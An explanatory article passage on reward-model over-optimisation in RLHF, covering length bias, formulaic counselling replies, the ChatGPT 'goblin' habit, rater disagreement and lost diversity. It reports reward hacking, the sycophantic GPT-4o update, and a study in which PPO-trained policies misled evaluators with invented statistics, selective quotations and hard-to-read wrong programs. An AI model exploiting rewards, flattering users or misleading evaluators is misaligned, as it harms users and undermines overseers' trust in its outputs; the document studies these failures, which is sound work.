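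Even a successful length correction need not prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with and without a length penalty. In both cases, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, so length was evidently not the only feature that the policies exploited. They also found that smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. These experiments used DPO and related methods rather than PPO.

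*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, describes a similar difficulty in commercial training. The model's developers tried to remove length bias from their reward model before reinforcement learning, but this often failed to prevent length bias during training. They therefore monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit the bias. This approach works for length because developers know to look for it and can measure it, but it is less useful for habits that nobody has anticipated.

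### Formulaic counselling and galactic stories

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied such habits in two subjective domains. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open 35-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps with an algorithm related to GRPO. At each step the policy generated 16 replies to each of 32 prompts.

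In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the writing task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's choices between stories.

The team used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. In MindEval, the policy holds ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge model marks 96 stories on 22 criteria, and the benchmark combines these marks into a score out of 100.

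Training on the reward model alone steadily raised the reward-model score in both tasks. The MindEval score rose to 3.69 before falling to 3.37, and the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. If these benchmarks are a fair estimate of quality, both runs show over-optimisation in the strict sense.

About half of the decline in the MindEval score came from one criterion, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Its average fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training. The other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient, each fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

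The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60% over training. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repeated phrases also appeared in the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%.

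Any one of these replies might look acceptable, but the policy had learned to combine advice, summaries and lists in conversation after conversation. In one, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy's reply opened with "Okay", retold the patient's week in clinical terms, explained that the patient had noticed the trigger but not paused, listed three techniques in bullet points, and asked which felt workable. A policy trained with Baldo and colleagues' remedy only asked what the patient had done, said or felt as the irritation grew. Advice, summaries and lists all have a place in counselling, and psychologists may well have preferred some replies that contained them.

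### Penalties written during training

The remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties while the policy is training. Every five steps, a large language model receives 32 recent replies with their reward-model scores and labels showing which have a positive advantage. It identifies faults that the reward model seems to be rewarding and describes them so that a judge can check for them in a single reply. Each round adds at most one penalty, and only if the fault appears in replies to at least two prompts.

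A smaller judge model checks every new reply against the current list. The policy then trains on

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty is dropped from the list once no reply in a batch triggers it. Penalties are proposed during training without delaying it, but judging every reply takes extra computation.

The method produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties targeted habits such as asking several questions in one reply, offering a menu of options, and lecturing unprompted on why an exercise works. The story penalties targeted habits such as raising the stakes to a cosmic scale, having villains change sides after one short speech, and repeating the theme in an epilogue.

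| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained with penalties had lower reward-model scores but did better on the benchmarks. Their results also declined after the best checkpoint, though by less than half as much. Some of each decline may be due to chance, because the best of many noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck.

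After training on the reward model alone, more than 90% of counselling replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The penalties suppressed the habits they described, but the lower average doesn't show that the replies were better, because the same judge model had enforced the same list during training.

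The benchmarks are more independent, but GLM 5.2, the model that proposed the penalties, also simulated the patients in MindEval and judged the conversations. Baldo and colleagues checked this by having two other language models judge the same conversations. Their scores also declined without penalties, and late in training they favoured Dynalize by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single judge. But language models may share biases that patients don't, and no clinicians or readers took part in the evaluation.

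MindEval also measures some of what the penalties target. Dynalize's largest lead, 1.14 points, was on the criterion for natural and unformulaic replies. It led by 0.19 to 0.35 points on the other four criteria, and these smaller leads are better evidence that the counselling itself improved.

Dynalize may also have reached a higher peak because its penalties gave the policy access to the judgment of a larger language model, which training on the reward model alone did not. Some of the improvement may have come from this guidance rather than from stopping the exploitation of the reward model. A run with a fixed list of penalties, written before training, would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparisons don't include one. The counselling result also comes from a single run with penalties and a single run without.

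Dynalize can only respond to a habit after it appears. The "Okay" opening spread just as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. The method also depends on a language model recognising the fault in a sample of 32 replies, where a subtle clinical mistake may be harder to notice than repeated openings or stacked questions.

### Attempts to correct the reward model

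A reward model might penalise repetition if its input included more of the conversation. Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, with the reward model scoring each reply given the earlier ones. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept increasing. Some of the same patterns appeared, including stacked questions and menus of options. Even a reward model that scored whole conversations perfectly would not detect that the policy gave the same kind of reply to thousands of different patients.

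They also tried to correct the reward model's mistakes by retraining it. They paired high-scoring counselling replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, always marking the reply without penalties as better. This added about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of about 30,000. The reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%.

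A new policy trained on this reward model showed the same rise and fall in MindEval. When the team ran Dynalize with the new reward model, most of the penalties it produced differed from the earlier ones. One was for replies so short they seemed dismissive, such as a bare "Night." at the end of a conversation. The original penalties were mostly for replies that were too long or elaborate, so the correction may have gone too far, as it did in the reward models that penalised padding. Stacked questions also reappeared on the new list, so the retraining had not fully removed some of the faults it targeted.

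This result shows that a list of known faults is not enough to predict what a policy will exploit next. The test accuracies were nearly identical, so they didn't predict the change in behaviour either. But this was only one round of retraining in one domain, so it doesn't rule out producing a safe reward model with better data.

An earlier hobby project had similar trouble, despite repeated human corrections. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes using PPO to train a small language model to write folk tunes in a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen ran about 23 rounds of training, rated new samples between rounds, and accumulated some 7,400 ratings. The policy kept collapsing into tunes that repeated the same note or short phrase.

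Repetition proved hard to prevent, though it had seemed an easy fault for a reward model to catch. Branwen added automatic rules that marked known bad patterns as losers, and the list grew to more than a hundred snippets, but later runs still collapsed. Strengthening the KL penalty only changed the timing of the collapse, which came suddenly after a long stable period. In a blind test of a policy saved before its expected collapse, Branwen preferred its tunes to those of the original model in 93 of 210 comparisons. That is too close to half to show that PPO had made the music worse, but PPO hadn't made it much better.

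Branwen suspected that there were too few ratings, and the training batches were also much smaller than OpenAI's, so the failure is weak evidence of what PPO could do with music today. But it shows that a policy can keep producing an obvious fault, even when the training data contains many examples of it, if the reward model fails to learn the general pattern. Branwen gave up on poetry after a few rounds because the poems were slow to rate and each was "broken differently", which left even less of a pattern to learn.

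### Goblins in ChatGPT

Unwanted habits can also reach products with many users. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) proposes that human raters slightly preferred answers with certain words, so models learned to overuse them. Outsiders cannot easily test this because companies publish little about their raters or training data. OpenAI could investigate a similar habit in its own models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and rose further with GPT-5.4, particularly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Replies with this personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions per reply as other replies.

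OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same training tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference in score, but a small difference can be enough for a policy to exploit, as the "Okay" example shows.

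Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, yet mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass between models, since developers sometimes use a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. Many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. The investigation also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

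In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex.

The published evidence on the goblins points to a misdirected reward rather than over-optimisation proper. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the wrong feature, but published no measurements of the reward and of overall quality at successive stages of training, so the replies may have been improving in every other respect as the goblins became more frequent. The habit also did less harm than the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A single goblin could be charming, as OpenAI points out, and the habit became a fault only through repetition.

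## When raters disagree or approve the wrong answer

Suppose that 1,000 people compare two replies, A and B, and 600 of them choose A. At least three explanations would fit that vote:

- Random noise: everyone would prefer A after a careful reading, but the raters are in a hurry, and each has a 40% chance of picking the wrong reply.
- Stable taste: A is brief and B is detailed. Of the raters, 600 like brief replies and 400 like detailed ones, and all of them would choose the same way again.
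- A shared mistake: B is the better reply, because A makes a confident false claim. Only 400 raters noticed.

People may call a task subjective for any of these reasons, but the reward model is trained only on the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it learns to score A higher by log(600/400), or about 0.405, whichever reason applies. Training then pushes the policy towards A, which is right if the vote was noisy, wrong if A's claim is false, and favours the 600 raters who chose A over the other 400 if tastes differ.

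A developer could find out whether disagreement comes from noise or from differences in taste by asking the same raters again. If it were pure noise, a rater would repeat the earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas raters with stable tastes would always repeat it. Asking again won't expose a shared mistake, because raters who missed the false claim once will probably miss it again. To find it, the developer would need a better check, such as giving raters more time or the source document, or asking an expert.

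### How each kind affects the reward model

Random labelling errors shrink the gaps between replies' scores but don't change their order. If careful raters would choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, the score gap should be 2.20. Flipping one label in five at random lowers A's share to 74% and the gap to 1.05. If the starting policy is equally likely to produce either reply and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy is still about 35,000 times as likely to produce A as B.

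Noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. With these labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as with clean ones to find out which of two similar replies people prefer. This fits the finding by Aouad and colleagues that noise does not change how fast the attainable gain grows with data. But when comparisons are scarce, noise leaves larger errors in the reward model for the policy to exploit.

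This assumes that raters are equally likely to make errors on every kind of reply. Raters who skim long replies and give them the benefit of the doubt make errors that favour length, and collecting more comparisons does not average out those errors.

When raters' tastes differ, the reward model learns an average preference that doesn't record who preferred what. Developers often make this worse by collecting several votes on each pair of outputs and keeping only the majority's choice. If 60% of the population prefers output A to output B, a majority of five raters will choose A 68% of the time, which raises the learned reward gap between the two from 0.405 to 0.77. The majority labels exaggerate A's popularity if the raters disagreed because of taste, but they are better than single votes if the disagreement was noise, because a majority is right more often than a single rater.

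When raters share a mistake, the reward model learns it. Collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more confident, and held-out comparisons don't reveal the mistake because they contain it too. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarisation project in which labellers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the trained model copied heavily. The labellers thought the results were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

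### How much disagreement is taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Even after setting aside pairs where everyone was undecided or had only a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

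The team then read samples of these disputed pairs to work out the causes, which could overlap. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and formatting in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of cases the request was ambiguous. One user had asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and the choice between the two replies depended on which verse a rater liked. Factual errors and other faults in the replies played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

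Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the raters to choose again. Two replies can differ in length even when none of the raters who compared them has a stable preference about length. Classifying the examples also took some judgment. When three of the researchers labelled the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

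Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, lean towards the opposite view for a different dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. Raters disagree on 37% of its comparisons, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to random noise. Both views may be right about their own data, since how much of the disagreement is noise depends on the requests, the raters and how carefully they work.

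Standard reward models do not distinguish pairs on which raters agree from pairs on which they are split. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's choices in the MultiPref dataset. On pairs where raters clearly agreed, it gave the reply it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, and its predictions were about as decisive where raters were split. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it still gave one reply a 66% chance.

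### What agreement figures mean

Most published agreement figures for subjective tasks are well below 100%. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, a difference within the margin of error. Even this level of agreement required detailed instructions, a shared chat room, regular feedback and continuous monitoring.

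*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported raw agreement of 72–77% between raters without correcting for chance. Two people choosing between two replies at random would agree half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 73% raw agreement is therefore about 0.46 and 77% is about 0.54.

A reward model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between raters is not a ceiling on the model's accuracy. On a pair that splits people 60/40, two random raters agree 52% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random rater 60% of the time. Similarly, if every pair has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time, two raters agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers in the summarisation project did,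 but a perfect reward model would match each rater 84% of the time.

Agreement also depends on how close the replies are in quality. In a model of labelling from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), doubling the spread of quality among the replies raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%, with no change in the raters' skill. Low agreement may therefore mean that the choices were close.

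This makes it hard to compare results on fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The best of these models picked the winner in 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model used as a judge without special training. But *LitBench* left out pairs with similar vote totals, and each total combines the opinions of many readers.

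The reward model performed much worse on stories written by language models. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories and asked crowdworkers to compare the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Since these were the extremes of 64 candidates, large differences in score evidently corresponded to small differences in appeal. The stories may have been of similar quality, or the reward model may have transferred poorly from human writing. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model from this project to train their story-writing policy, whose stories collapsed to one galactic theme.

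In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters judged 500 pairs of story continuations. A 32-billion-parameter reward model that wrote out an analysis before choosing agreed with them on 68.3% of the pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The team then trained a 72-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the better reward model. In a human evaluation on 300 new prompts, its stories beat those of the fine-tuned model 72.4% of the time and lost 17.5%. They also won 62.7% of comparisons with stories from a policy trained the same way on the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that is wrong about nearly a third of pairs can still produce a large improvement, because training averages over thousands of judgments and random errors partly cancel. The evaluation covers only the finished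 policy, so it does not show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

If lack of expertise caused most disagreement, experts should agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this on mental health advice in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Four language models replied to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and ADHD. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

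The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. It was 0.269 for all the ratings pooled, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters or from error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure to 0.525, which is still only fair. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about replies on ADHD (0.46 points).

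Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was consistently applying a different standard. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was generous to replies that could not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not come back. Expert C put cultural context first and gave the lowest ratings overall.

The experts disagreed most about how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Almost no reply contained one, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Of the 170 replies that Expert A rated 4, Expert C rated 163 as 2. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 on this factor, which means the experts agreed less than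 they would by chance.

That negative figure can arise when one expert gives lower marks throughout, so it doesn't mean that the two experts ranked the replies in opposite orders. A constant difference in strictness would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because a rater who takes two points off every reply still prefers the same ones. The low agreement scores therefore somewhat overstate the problem for RLHF.

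Averaging the ratings would still rank the replies almost entirely by Expert A's standard, because Expert C's marks on this factor hardly varied. The explicit reminder that Expert C wanted would barely affect the average, and a policy that almost never wrote one would have little chance to learn to do so. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages reflect no expert's actual judgment.

Three psychiatrists can show that experts sometimes disagree on principle, but not how often. Other work suggests that agreement depends heavily on the question. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated simulated conversations for safety, using a scoring guide with narrower questions. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged chatbots' replies to a user whose delusion grew over time. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.761 on how far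 a chatbot had recognised the problem, but only 0.350 on how much emotional support it gave. Most reward models learn a single overall preference, which combines questions with high and low agreement.

### One score for a divided audience

Suppose that the 60/40 vote does reflect taste, and that the reference model writes brief and detailed replies equally often. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a brief reply by exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the policy writes brief replies 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule for two replies: if a share p of raters prefers a reply, the best policy writes it with probability proportional to

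π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Reported values of β typically range from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy writes A under different conditions.

| β | 60% prefer A, even start | 51% prefer A, even start | 60% prefer A, reference model writes A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% | 20% |
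| 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 69% | 99.7% |

The policy matches the population's preferences only if β = 1 and the policy starts out evenly split. A penalty that heavy would also hold back improvements that everyone wants.

Better scoring cannot fix this, because a policy's reward is the average score of its replies. If A scores 1 and B scores 0.6, a policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.84, while one that always writes A averages 1. If both score 0.8, every mix averages 0.8, so no mix earns more reward than another. A mix can never average more than its higher-scoring reply, so scoring replies one at a time cannot reward variety.

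The KL penalty can make a mix of replies optimal, but the proportions then depend on β and the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring reply and ignores minority preferences, which it calls preference collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward naturally leads to such narrowing, even when several replies are valid and the reward is not faulty.

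Whether collapse is bad depends on how people use the model. If the policy writes one reply for a reader whose taste is unknown, always choosing A pleases 60% of readers, while a random 60/40 mix pleases only 52%. The mix does better when a reader asks for two drafts and keeps the one they prefer. Two A drafts still please 60% of readers, two random draws from the mix please 76%, and one draft of each style pleases everyone.

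Slocum and colleagues propose changing the penalty. They give the KL term's two jobs separate weights, α for keeping replies varied and β for keeping them close to the reference model, so that the best policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

With α = 1 and a starting policy that favours neither answer, a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 policy at any β. In their experiments with a version of DPO, a model trained in the standard way kept writing about "Dr. Amelia" when asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor. Their method produced more varied doctors and relatives. It worked best at settings between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell when α was too high. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, because favouring the majority filters out mistakes when disagreement is random error.

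### Evidence of lost diversity

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the loss under PPO. They fine-tuned four small models to summarise Reddit posts, trained them with PPO, and sampled ten summaries for each of 2,000 posts. The table gives the number of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long, as a share of all such sequences in the ten summaries.

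| Policy | Fine-tuned only | PPO | PPO with curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 |

Summaries of the same post also became more alike in meaning. For the smaller Gemma model, their average similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.70, where 1 means identical.

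Part of the drop in the table may come from length, since longer texts repeat more phrases. A version of the measure that corrects for length fell less, from 0.844 to 0.735 for the same model. Some narrowing is also desirable in summarisation, because ten faithful summaries of one post should be similar. On everyday requests, the uncorrected measure for this model fell only from 0.186 to 0.169.

The curiosity bonus is an extra reward for unfamiliar wording. A small network predicts the language model's internal state after the next token, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is poor. The bonus applies only when the policy picks a token other than its most likely one, and it shrinks as the network learns to predict that choice. It recovered part of the lost variety in all four models and lowered the reward-model score at most slightly. But Sun and colleagues took that score from the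 reward model used in training, so it is weak evidence that the summaries were equally good.

Raters may contribute to the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that raters tend to choose the more typical of two equally correct replies, so even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour conventional text. More preference data does not remove this bias. The paper also cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar, which raters would not notice if they saw one story at a time.

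### When people approve wrong answers

Measuring the mistakes raters share requires a task where the right answer is known but hard for the raters to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a short program.

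They trained both policies with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

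The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer, with access to the full passage, and ten minutes per program, with the ability to run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after PPO.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
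|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after PPO | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after PPO in every case, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained policy supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers both before and after PPO, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they had not become lazier.

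A later critique, based on examining the code and repeating part of the experiment, found serious problems in the reading task. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could not check whether the argument was true. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage, which GPT-4o estimated were too few to settle the answer to between 86% and 89% of the questions. A policy trained under these conditions can learn to sound right, but it can't learn to answer correctly more often. In the repeat of the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

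The critics then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, along with the reward. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts stopped the original decline.

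Members of the original team replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate hurried judges who can't check a long article, and that cutting inputs short is common in practice. But the paper had not mentioned either choice, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally avoid both.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF produced the misleading answers. It does not overturn the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after PPO, even though they had the passage. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. They found that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but doubted that this explained most of the effect. The programming experiment is also limited because its reward was a pair of easy tests rather than a learned model of human preference.

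The reading experiment is best understood as a test of what PPO does when the reward cannot depend on the truth. Subjective domains can come close to this. Someone who rates a counselling reply may know only what the patient wrote, and a rater who skims a post can't tell whether a summary left out something important. Most such tasks also have no answer key, so a developer would see approval rise without seeing that errors were rising too.

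### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

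OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Those other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

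Automated evaluations before release looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their responses with those of other users, and people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and launched the update.

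By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company described its decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A policy that learns to please users in the moment should do well on both the tests and the reward. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended over many conversations.

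OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment. OpenAI does not name PPO, say how much each change contributed, or plot reward against quality, so the account can't establish over-optimisation in the strict sense. It is also unclear whether the users who liked the replies were making a mistake or expressing a taste. A thumbs-up given seconds after a reply doesn't show whether someone who enjoys being told that a rash decision is brave will still enjoy it a month later or will wish that the model had objected.

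After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and A/B tests look good.

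## Tasks where a small change turns a good answer into a bad one

A task is sensitive if a small change to a reply, or to its context, can greatly change how good the reply is. For example, telling a ChatGPT user that a decision is brave can be kind or dangerous, depending on the decision. In sensitive tasks, a reward-model error that would hardly matter elsewhere can ruin the reply.

### Changes to the reply and changes to the context

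Changing one word can ruin a joke. In "I told my friend she was drawing her eyebrows too high. She looked surprised," the last word describes both her reaction and her eyebrows. Replacing it with "annoyed" removes the joke. Swapping two people can ruin a summary in the same way. In the post about the girlfriend, she made the writer admit to having fallen for a friend. A summary in which a friend makes the writer admit to having fallen for the girlfriend uses nearly the same words but tells a happy story.

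A change in context can also make a good reply bad. A counsellor who says "You did everything you could" may comfort a grieving patient who nursed a dying father for months. If the counsellor says the same sentence to a patient who has just admitted to ignoring their father's calls on the night he died, it suggests that the counsellor wasn't listening.

Sensitive tasks need not be subjective. One wrong digit ruins a calculation, but a program can detect the error. Subjective tasks need not be sensitive either. The quality of a thank-you note is a matter of taste, but most rewording doesn't make it bad. A single task can also be sensitive in one respect and tolerant in another. For example, a summary of the post can be phrased in many ways but must not confuse the girlfriend with the friend.

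### The width of the acceptable region

A simple model shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose that replies lie along a line, with similar replies close together. Let e be the distance between the best reply and the reward model's favourite, meaning the reply it scores highest. Let w be the width of the region of acceptable replies. The quality of the reward model's favourite is then

quality = exp(−e² / 2w²)

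| Width w | Quality when e = 1 | Largest e that keeps quality at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The same error e lowers quality by 12% when the width w of the region of good replies is 2, and by 99% when w is 1/3. The loss depends only on the ratio of e to w, so if the region is six times narrower, the reward model's highest-scoring reply must be six times closer to the best reply to keep the loss the same.

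The model also describes training. Suppose the best reply is at 0, the reply the reward model scores highest is at 1, and the policy starts at −3 and moves steadily towards 1. The proxy reward rises all the way.

| Policy's position | Quality, w = 2 | Quality, w = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

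Both columns show over-optimisation in the strict sense after position 0. The fall is small in the tolerant task, where the final policy is still much better than the first, but it removes nearly all the improvement in the sensitive task. Quality is above 0.5 for about 84% of the path in the tolerant task but only about 20% in the sensitive one, where a developer who tests a few checkpoints could easily miss the good ones.

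Real policies produce a range of replies rather than a single one, and a joke may have several good endings. The model omits both complications to isolate the effect of width.

### Why a learned score misses narrow peaks

So far e has been a fixed number, but a narrow region also tends to make the reward model's error larger. The reason lies partly in how a reward model computes its score. Its output layer multiplies the network's internal state at the end of the reply, a long vector h, by a vector of weights v. The difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt is therefore

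r(A) − r(B) = v · (h(A) − h(B))

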